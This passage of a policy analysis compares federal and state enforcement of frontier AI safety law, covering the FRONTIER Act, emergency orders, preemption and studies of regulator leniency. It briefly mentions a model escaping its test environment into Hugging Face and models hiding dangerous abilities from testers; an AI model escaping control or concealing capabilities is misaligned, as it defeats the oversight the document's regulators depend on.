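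Some of the evidence is also secret. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester must know which answers are right, and federal law classifies much of that knowledge. Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign government has stolen a model's weights before the developer does. The federal government clears some state officials to see classified material, mostly for counterterrorism and emergency work, but a state attorney general could not count on getting the material in time or being able to use it in open court. This argument applies to only some cases, though. In the Hugging Face attack, much of the important evidence was in OpenAI's own records, which a state can subpoena.

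Few people can design a test that shows whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and AI companies employ many of them. Fifty state offices would compete for the rest, and most would need them only occasionally. A single national team could examine every large developer and notice when one is much more careless than the others. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that the work is also getting harder as models become more capable and their reasons for acting less clear. The institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers.

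An agency can also supervise a company continuously instead of opening a case after something has gone wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. In the imagined California case, the state learned of the false monitoring records forty days after the company did. A supervisor who already had access to those records might have spotted the problem before the engineers did, or asked why no report had arrived by the deadline. The agency would still need specialists, because a supervisor who did not know what to look for would have missed the problem too.

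Supporters in Congress pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, spoke of "a four-alarm fire". Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had joined the effort earlier, after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to LawAI, a think tank on law and AI.

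Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's support is weak evidence that a federal agency would be strict, because developers have another reason to want one. Trahan promised them "a single, clear national standard", which would spare them from dealing with many states.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed federal design is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. Under the bill, a developer's duties grow with its size.

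Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. It would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A large frontier developer would also have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, and register with the government. It would also have to send in a summary, normally quarterly, of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. A very large frontier developer would have to do all this and hire an independent verification organization, a licensed private body that assesses whether the developer's safety practices are good enough.

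A large developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The state statutes use only revenue, so the federal test would cover a company that spends heavily and sells little. But a company with no revenue would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent.

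The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. It counts loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, and its exception for tests applies only to deception, as California's does. OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape into Hugging Face, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A rival bill from Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, might not have covered the attack, because it applies only to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

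### The under secretary and the verification organizations

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would handle most of the administrative work. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, write licensing rules for verification organizations, define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties, and set up a confidential channel for incident reports. The rules must go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites criticism and answers the serious points. Six months is very little time for that, especially for an office that starts with no staff.

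The minimum requirements could improve considerably on state law, which lets a developer protect itself by writing a vague framework. A federal rule could demand risk thresholds specific enough for an outsider to check. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office nonetheless calls the rulemaking power "narrow." It is hard to justify letting the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let companies build an equally dangerous model with less computing, the office could not extend the law to it.

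Under the bill, private verification organizations would do the technical work for the very large developers, and the office has no direction to test models itself. An organization applying for a license must submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how its methods will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate, so the office needs staff who can judge the quality of the tests.

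A licensed organization would have access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so that the developer could not edit the findings first. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the organization would have seven days to report the change. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

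The organization must decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. Under a literal reading of the test, the model would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. Nobody can estimate either number with much confidence, so two competent organizations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

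The bill also does not expressly penalize a developer for rejecting the corrections that an assessment recommends. The developer has 14 days to tell the organization what it will do about them, and the bill penalizes a failure to respond. The organization then gives its opinion of the developer's answer. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a firm rule there might close this gap.

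### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover training and internal use as well as public release. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. A verification organization that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

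The process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent. If the Secretary serves an order on May 1, the developer has until May 11 to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer waits until the last day, the Secretary has until June 10 to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on June 15, so the Secretary would have as little as five days to replace it with a final order.

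A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is unlawful or arbitrary, and the developer can appeal that court's decision. Until the order is final, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could lose the use of its best model for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right. That is a serious power to give one official, but a court that took six weeks to hear the government's first request might be useless in an emergency.

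This part of the bill makes poor use of the federal government's access to classified information. At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, and the bill makes no exception for classified material. It also does not require the Secretary to consult any intelligence agency. Lieu's bill would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult intelligence officials first. Senate Republicans have proposed a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Energy already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it would start with scientists who have security clearances, while Commerce would have to find or borrow them.

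### Who could take a developer to court

The FRONTIER Act divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Write rules, review incident reports, keep the register, license verification organizations | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Check each year that a large developer follows its framework | Outside auditor hired by the developer |
| Assess whether a very large developer's safety practices are adequate | Verification organization hired by the developer |
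| Suspend or restrict a model in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce |
| Sue for penalties and injunctions under the reporting and verification rules | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Sue to enforce an emergency order | US Attorney General |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary cannot sue anyone, so every federal penalty case would depend on lawyers at the Justice Department, which reports to a different member of the cabinet and has its own priorities. Some other federal enforcers, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, can bring their own civil suits. If the specialists at Commerce concluded that a developer had hidden a serious incident, the Justice Department could still decline the case without publicly explaining why.

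The two departments might not have the same information. The US Attorney General would receive redacted audits and assessments and could request the unredacted assessments. But the bill sends incident reports to the Under Secretary and to state attorneys general who have opted in, not to the US Attorney General. It also expressly allows verification organizations to refer violations for prosecution but has no such provision for the Under Secretary, who could still contact the Justice Department. The Under Secretary would have no subpoena power, so if a company's report looked incomplete, the office could ask questions or order another assessment but could not compel testimony.

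### The money in the June draft

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had published a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It gave the administrative work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing body in the Commerce Department that tests models and develops voluntary standards. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center in fiscal years 2027 through 2029. The Center could also charge fees to large developers and verification organizations, and spend the money without a congressional appropriation. The Commerce Secretary could hire technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary.

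Critics complain that the July bill creates its new office in a single line and gives it no money, and they are largely right. Only a definition establishes the post, by identifying the Under Secretary and stating that the Secretary makes the appointment. The bill authorizes no appropriation, grants no special hiring or pay powers, and never mentions the existing Center. It requires large developers to pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registration. It also omits the draft's provision letting the office keep its fees. Without such a provision, federal agencies must ordinarily hand the money they collect to the Treasury.

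The contrast is somewhat less stark than those facts suggest. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the $100 million. Congress can also fund an office without a separate authorization, and Commerce could reassign some existing staff. The draft had weaknesses too, including that the Center's legal basis would have expired three years after enactment, when the Center might have done about two years of useful work. The draft also barred governments from regulating companies with information those companies had given the Center. A developer could have argued that this bar covered the audits on which an enforcement case would depend.

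The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protection, which promised reinstatement and double back pay to workers who suffered retaliation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the omission odd because the new incident channel accepts reports from the public, including employees. An office with no subpoena power would depend heavily on employees who come forward.

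The June draft, however, did not authorize emergency orders. In seven weeks the sponsors gave the government much more power over frontier developers and removed the money for the staff who would advise on how to use that power.

### Capture, delay and disuse

The office would be at real risk of capture because it would deal mainly with what Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, called a "handful of companies". The very large developers would also choose their own verification organizations, which would give those organizations a reason to be lenient if they want to keep their clients.

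The bill includes some protection against industry capture. Licensed organizations must follow conflict-of-interest rules, and they can lose their licenses if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. Congress's auditors would report every year on the organizations' independence. These safeguards would do little if the industry captured the Under Secretary. The bill does not require Senate confirmation for that position, although the other under secretaries of commerce need it. Confirmation would at least let senators ask about a nominee's ties to the industry.

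Defenders of an agency can better reply that an enforcer without expertise also depends on the companies. A state lawyer who cannot read a model's logs has to rely heavily on the developer's explanation of them. The fees in the June draft would also have helped protect the Center from pressure from Congress, because legislators could not have defunded it simply by cutting its appropriation. The fees would not have protected it from its own leaders, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's refusal to request its funding shows.

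The objection about delay is harder to answer. Developers don't have to hire a verification organization until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that license. If the rules took six months and the first license another six, the hiring deadline would fall two years after enactment, and the first assessment could arrive six months later. California's statute took effect about three months after the governor signed it, because it relied on existing offices.

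Supporters can reply that several duties would not have to wait for the assessments. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the day of enactment, and large developers would need a framework and an auditor within a year. Building on the existing Center, as the June draft did, would shorten the wait further. The slow start would also happen only once, and an effective agency could then supervise developers for decades. This reply is weaker because the bill would restrict state frontier AI rules immediately, before its own framework duties begin.

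An administration that dislikes the law could also leave much of it unused. The statute would let the US Attorney General sue and let the Secretary issue emergency orders, but it would require neither. Under Heckler v. Chaney, courts would be very reluctant to question a refusal to act. If the Secretary never appointed an Under Secretary, nobody would license verification organizations, and the duty to hire one would never begin. The emergency power is especially fragile because the exclusivity clause bars every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who ignored a verification organization's warning would not have to publish the decision.

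This is a practical concern under the current administration. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to engage in "self-policing". Days before the June draft appeared, he ordered a system of voluntary federal reviews for new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Congress could make the law harder to ignore by adding a deadline for licensing decisions and requiring the Secretary to answer each emergency referral in writing. Courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, as the Supreme Court explained in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004). Someone with standing could therefore sue over a missed 180-day deadline, though the judge could not dictate the rule's content. State attorneys general are the other safeguard, but they can opt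 in only under regulations that the Under Secretary is not required to write.

The current bill is unlikely to resolve these problems. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no text had followed. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They could include a stronger agency in a new bill, but they would need Trump's signature or Republican votes to override his veto.

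## The case for shared enforcement

In the strongest version of concurrent enforcement for frontier AI, Congress would write one set of duties, a specialist federal office would collect reports, and every state attorney general could sue over a violation. Developers would follow the same rules nationwide, and if one office turned down a good case, another could still bring it.

The main reason to want a second enforcer is that the first may not act. Courts will almost never order a federal agency to enforce a statute, and SB 53 leaves the decision to seek a penalty with a single state official. Under a shared law, another office can bring the case if the first does not. Ohio's attorney general, who cannot sue under SB 53, could sue over a model built in San Francisco that endangers people in Ohio. Colorado's Phil Weiser offered Congress much the same bargain.

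### How a shared law coordinates its enforcers

Many enforcers can get in each other's way, so Congress usually attaches conditions to a state's power to sue. The state must send its complaint to the federal authority, normally before filing. This gives federal lawyers time to warn that the state has misread the rule or is about to disrupt an investigation. The federal authority cannot veto the suit, but it can intervene, which means joining the case, arguing any point in it and appealing the result.

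Some statutes also limit parallel suits by making a state wait if the federal authority has already sued the company over the same violation. The remaining problem is who gets the money. A statute can specify who keeps a penalty or limit states to seeking compensation for their own residents. If it does neither, the enforcers have to bargain.

### Children's privacy, health records and consumer finance

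The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) restricts how websites and apps collect personal information from children under 13. The FTC writes the rules and enforces them. A state attorney general can also sue in federal court for an injunction, damages or restitution when a violation threatens or harms the state's residents. The state must notify the FTC, which can intervene in the suit. While an FTC case is pending, no state can start another against the same defendant over the same regulation. COPPA also bars states from imposing inconsistent liability, so it comes fairly close to one federal rule with many enforcers.

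States were slow to use COPPA. Texas brought the first state cases in December 2007, more than seven years after the FTC's rule took effect. Later cases were much larger. In 2019, New York and the FTC jointly settled with Google over YouTube for $170 million, of which New York received $34 million. Thirty-three states together sued Meta in 2023, partly under COPPA.

In 2009, Congress let states enforce the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law. The procedure resembles COPPA's, but a state can recover at most $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for violations of the same requirement. A court can also award the state its legal costs. States therefore tend to add claims under their own laws. Connecticut brought the first case in January 2010, against the insurer Health Net over a lost disk drive that held records on about 446,000 residents,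 and settled for $250,000 that July. HIPAA also sets only a federal minimum, leaving stricter state privacy laws in force.

Section 1042 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, goes furthest. It lets state attorneys general enforce the federal ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance, in state or federal court. But against national banks, they can enforce only the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulations, not the statute itself. The state must notify the bureau, which can intervene or move the case to federal court. The state does not have to wait for a federal case to finish. In 2017, Pennsylvania sued the student loan company Navient over conduct that the bureau had already challenged. Navient argued that Section 1042 required the state to wait, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2020.

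*State Attorneys General's Use of Concurrent Public Enforcement Authority in Federal Consumer Protection Laws* (2011), by Amy Widman and Prentiss Cox, found that states had used their powers to enforce these laws sparingly, mostly under a few statutes such as those on telemarketing. It found little sign of the reckless suits that opponents had predicted. This record is reassuring for companies, but a power that states seldom use is a weak safeguard when the federal government does nothing. The study came out just as section 1042 took effect, so it does not cover the Navient case or the largest COPPA cases. Those cases show that states can bring big cases under shared statutes, but not how often they do so.

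### The opt-in in the FRONTIER Act

The July House bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan borrows heavily from these models. It lets a state attorney general opt in to receive developers' incident reports and summaries of catastrophic risk. A separate opt-in covers the verification organizations' assessments and referrals. Each opt-in lets the attorney general sue under the corresponding part of the bill for an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so a late report could cost a developer far more than under SB 53.

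The opt-in would give every state access to incident reports, which even California's attorney general does not now have by right. But an administration could try to keep the states out by never issuing the regulations that govern opting in.

Unlike COPPA and HIPAA, the bill lets a state sue even if its own residents are not threatened. That suits a risk that crosses state lines, but the state still needs standing in federal court. A developer would probably argue that Ohio has no stake in a late report about an incident that harmed nobody there.

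The bill also gives the US Attorney General more control than the COPPA and HIPAA procedures do. Those statutes stop a state from starting a suit while a federal case is pending. The FRONTIER Act does too, but it also freezes an existing state suit if the US Attorney General sues over the same violation. The freeze lifts if the federal case ends without a binding resolution on the merits. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a developer could sue and settle cheaply, probably leaving the state with nothing to pursue. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state object to the settlement in court. The drafters also need to fix the reporting section's bar on new state suits, which cites the states' power to sue where it should cite the US Attorney General's.

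The bill does not say how penalties are to be divided or whether a state may keep the penalties it wins. Federal penalties ordinarily go to the Treasury. If these did too, a state would pay for a difficult case and receive none of the penalty. The bill also does not let a state recover its legal costs.

### What section 9 takes from the states

In return for the opt-in, states would lose much of their power to write frontier AI rules. Section 9 bars them from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets closely related state laws, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

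The bill does not define "new". California could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new, but the bill bans states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that its sponsors meant to reach existing statutes. Section 9 is also broader than the federal duties that would replace state law. It covers developers of any AI model, so a state could not demand incident reports even from a company whose models fall below the federal computing threshold.

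Under the bill, states would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their procurement rules and their laws protecting minors. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI would probably survive. But if California won an order requiring OpenAI to hire an outside safety auditor, the company could argue that the order itself imposed a new obligation in an area forbidden to the states. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they concern what employees disclose, not what developers must report. These protections matter because the bill has none of its own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized that omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

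Timing is a more immediate problem. Section 9 would take effect immediately, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for federal incident reports. For up to six months, developers might have no enforceable duty to report an incident to either government. Congress could close this gap by leaving state laws in place until the federal replacements are ready, as one supporter quoted in a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases asked it to do.

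The clause is still much narrower than the one in the sponsors' June draft, which would have blocked state laws on AI development generally for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against that freeze in June. Lori Trahan's office says the advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause. But section 9 has no end date, while the June freeze would have expired unless Congress renewed it.

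### The industry's case for one standard

The industry's best argument is that, without a national standard, the strictest state can set policy for the whole country. More states may also pass AI safety laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to revive a bill that would require safety plans and incident reports, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia opposes broad preemption but would still have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

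Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same panel in December that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. That is true of many AI laws, but mostly not of the frontier statutes, which place their heaviest duties on very large companies. As an example of a conflict, Schruers cited state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. Section 9 would not resolve that conflict, because it leaves age verification to the states.

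The association also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate came out in November 2025, when California had the country's only frontier safety statute, so it shows little about the cost of the three that exist now.

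None of this is an argument against having many enforcers, because a federal ceiling that state attorneys general also enforce would give companies one set of rules. The industry's objection is much stronger against a federal floor, under which developers would also have to follow any rules that state legislatures add.

### Trahan's turn toward a floor

Trahan moved toward a federal minimum standard on November 19, 2026, when she released an outline of a revised bill. Its "floor preemption" would preserve state laws more protective than the federal act and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

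Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July bill, which could lose its Republican sponsors if it became a floor.

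Under a federal floor, someone also has to decide which law is more protective. Illinois charges up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the July bill charges up to $1 million a day, so which penalty is stricter depends on how long the violation lasts. HIPAA's regulations define "more stringent" in some detail. Dodd-Frank lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state law conflicts with the federal one, and specifies that giving consumers greater protection is not a conflict. If Congress gave that job to the Under Secretary, a hostile administration could use it to strike down state laws, so states would need a quick way to challenge the decision in court.

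On the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggested that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them, according to Keith. States would then have less reason to add their own.

### A late report that Washington ignores

Suppose the imagined California developer discovers its incident on March 1, 2029, and reports it on April 10. The company is large enough for every statute to apply, and the federal authorities do nothing. Under the July bill's 72-hour rule, the report was due on March 4, so it is 37 days late and the maximum federal penalty is about $37 million.

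| Design | Who could still enforce the reporting rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling, federal enforcement only | Nobody | None |
| Federal ceiling with state opt-in, as in the July bill | Any state attorney general who has opted in | About $37 million |
| Federal floor | State attorneys general whose own reporting law survives, plus those who have opted in if the law keeps that option | The state's own penalty, or about $37 million under the opt-in |
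| No federal law | The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois | $1 million in each state for a first violation |

If only federal officials could enforce the ceiling, an employee could tell California's attorney general about the delay, but the office could do very little. It might still bring a consumer protection case if the company had publicly promised to report incidents on time. With the opt-in, an attorney general in any participating state could read the report in April, notify the federal government and sue.

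The federal floor would presumably displace California's reporting rule, because the state's 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal 72 hours. The state attorney general would then have no reporting rule to enforce unless the federal law also included the opt-in or California shortened its deadline. New York and Illinois have 72-hour rules that roughly match the federal one, and accounts of the outline differ on which state laws would survive. Politico's account has it displacing only less stringent laws, so an equally strict law would survive. Broadband Breakfast describes it as saving "more protective" laws, so an equally strict law might not. A floor that keeps the opt-in would leave the most enforcers in place.

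With no federal law, three states could act without waiting for Washington, but the rest would have only their general laws.

### Duplicate penalties, copycat suits and conflicting readings

The FRONTIER Act leaves some room for duplicate penalties. It stops states from suing alongside the US Attorney General over the same violation, but it does not stop two states from suing over the same late report. The developer could argue that each violation carries only one penalty, and a judge could take earlier payments into account when setting the amount. Congress could settle the question by capping the total penalty across all enforcers.

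A health privacy case shows what duplicate enforcement can look like. In 2018 the insurer Anthem paid the federal government $16 million over a data breach that exposed records on almost 79 million people. In 2020 it paid state attorneys general about $48 million more over the same breach, to settle claims under both HIPAA and state law. Together, the two payments came to less than a dollar per person affected. Whether that total was too much depends on the harm the breach caused rather than the number of enforcers.

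Shared enforcement could also encourage the "piggybacking" on other enforcers' cases that worries Dishman, because every state could learn from a federal complaint where to look. The FRONTIER Act would block copycat suits only while the federal case lasted. But a later suit can also help the people harmed. Pennsylvania sued Navient nine months after the bureau did, and in 2022, 39 attorneys general reached a $1.85 billion settlement with the company, mostly in canceled student debt. The bureau's own case did not end until 2024, for $120 million.

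The opposite danger, too little enforcement, may be greater in AI. If every state can sue over a late report, each may assume that California will. If the Under Secretary published the opt-in list, the public could at least see which attorneys general had the reports and did nothing.

Shared enforcement handles conflicting interpretations better than separate state statutes do. Two state attorneys general could still disagree about whether an escape from a test environment is a "loss of control", but they would be interpreting the same federal statute. Federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over suits for federal penalties, so the US Supreme Court could eventually settle the question for every state. The US Attorney General could also intervene earlier to argue for a consistent reading, though this depends on the Justice Department following the states' cases.

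## Where state and federal enforcers have policed the same firms

The choice between state and federal enforcement matters largely because the two may treat the same company differently. Researchers who compared them in banking, financial advice and construction safety concluded that state officials enforced essentially the same rules less strictly, on average, than federal officials did. It is less clear whether California would be lenient with an AI developer for the same reasons.

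### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose federal examiners give poor ratings to 8 percent of the banks they visit, and state examiners give them to 4 percent. The federal examiners may be stricter, they may visit worse banks, or the two groups may be applying different laws. The difference in laws makes a direct comparison impossible in AI for now, because there is no federal frontier AI statute to enforce.

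Companies can also choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, after its previous regulators began looking harder at its property appraisals and risky loans. Anyone who later compared regulators would have found a risky lender under a lenient regulator, but couldn't have told from that whether the leniency had encouraged risky lending or attracted a lender that was already taking risks.

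A natural experiment avoids much of this difficulty. In one, an outside rule or event determines which regulator a firm gets, for reasons unrelated to how well the firm behaves. If the law also stays the same, a change in how strictly the firm is treated probably comes from the regulator.

### Banks that state and federal examiners visit in turn

A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 months, or 18 for smaller banks. This rotation is an unusually good natural experiment because the order is set by the calendar, regardless of the bank's condition. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used it in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how the two sets of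 examiners rated the same bank.

Each examination ends with a rating from 1, the best, to 5, the worst. A bad rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and make it harder to get a merger approved. The study covers examinations from 1996 through 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination stayed in the rotation, so the comparison is limited to banks that looked fairly healthy.

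The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. It describes federal examiners as downgrading "almost twice as frequently", which slightly overstates the difference. The federal share was 69 percent for downgrades to 3 or worse. At banks overseen by the Federal Reserve, the Fed made 73 percent of the downgrades.

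State examiners also partly undid the federal ratings. At a bank's first federal examination in the study, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks. At the state examination that followed, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about 5 per 100. These differences are substantial because ratings seldom changed.

When the stricter federal examiners had their turn, the banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns, though their lending grew at about the same rate. Some began adjusting their books in the six months before the federal examiners arrived. If they did so to prepare for a stricter examination, the true gap in strictness was probably wider than the gap in ratings.

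The best evidence that state examiners were too lenient, rather than federal examiners too strict, comes from what happened to the banks later. Banks that federal examiners had rated worse than state examiners did were more likely to end up in severe distress. States with larger gaps between the two sets of ratings also had higher rates of bank failure. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures. Their draft abstract said that the inconsistency made regulation less effective, while the published abstract says only that it "may" do so.

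State regulators disputed the research, and their professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, sent comments on an earlier version (CSBS, 2012). State officials questioned some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks, since the Federal Reserve was one of the regulators being compared. That is a fair reason to check the work carefully, but it does not explain why the FDIC, which employed none of the researchers, also rated banks more harshly than the states did.

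The start of the rotation also shows how alternating examiners can weaken the stricter regulator's influence. Many banks that had faced both state and federal examiners in every round now faced the stricter federal examiners only every other round. Their ratings improved relative to those of similar banks outside the rotation, and they reported fewer bad loans.

If a law did no more than let either government sue over a late AI incident report, a state's failure to act would not block a federal suit. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a small federal settlement could end a state's case.

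### Why the state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues looked for conditions under which the gap between state and federal ratings grew. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each condition, which is roughly the difference between an ordinary case and a fairly unusual one.

| Condition | How much wider the gap became |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | About 50% |
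| A larger bank | About 30% |
| Fewer state examiners leaving for jobs in finance | About 25% |
| Weaker growth in house prices | About 20% |
| Less of the department's budget spent on training | About 10% |

Local unemployment mattered most. The researchers concluded that state examiners cared more than federal ones about protecting the local economy, and were more lenient with banks when jobs were scarce. The motive is understandable, but weak banks most need attention during a recession.

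The researchers found no sign that corruption explained the leniency. They also rejected a revolving-door explanation, in which examiners go easy on banks in the hope of working for them later. States whose examiners often moved into finance were stricter, and the researchers took such moves as a sign that the examiners were good at their jobs. That is plausible, but it uses the same rate of moves both to test for a revolving door and to measure examiners' skill. An ambitious examiner might also win a bank's respect, and a job offer, by being tough.

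### Investment advisers whom Congress handed to the states

The second natural experiment began with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to have more time for hedge funds, so it moved oversight of investment advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state securities regulators, effective January 2012. The advisers still had the same legal duty to put their clients' interests first.

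*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared 2,089 firms that moved from SEC to state oversight with 4,683 that stayed under the SEC and managed less than $1 billion. It tracked client complaints against almost 90,000 people who worked at these firms between 2009 and 2014.

In an average year, about 1.07 percent of these people received a complaint. After the move, the rate at the transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the other firms, or three to four more people per thousand each year. Complaints were falling across the industry as the financial crisis receded, so this was a relative increase. More of the complaints alleged that an adviser had broken their duty to clients or misrepresented an investment, but allegations of fraud did not increase significantly.

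More complaints could also mean better enforcement, if clients thought their state regulator would listen. Jonathan Reuter of Boston College, commenting on an earlier version of the paper in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"* (2018), noted that the choice of regulator could change how much misconduct comes to light, as well as the number of false alarms.

Charoenwong and colleagues tested this by looking at where complaints had increased. The increase was larger where state regulators had fewer staff for each firm, and among advisers working more than 50 miles from the regulator. If good state regulators had been making clients more willing to complain, it should have been largest near well-staffed offices. People with earlier complaints against them accounted for much of the increase. Statistically weak evidence also suggested that state regulators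 were less likely than the SEC to discipline an adviser after a complaint. Worse service therefore explains the increase better than a greater willingness to complain.

The size of the effect is less certain, and the researchers called it "suggestive." The SEC's workload also changed when it lost the midsize advisers and gained the hedge funds, so some of the gap could have come from a change in how the SEC treated the firms it kept.

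### Construction sites under state and federal inspectors

The evidence from workplace safety is less favorable to federal enforcement. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created a federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), but let states run their own programs in its place. Twenty-one states, including California, have long done so for private employers. The federal government pays up to half the cost, and state rules differ little from federal ones.

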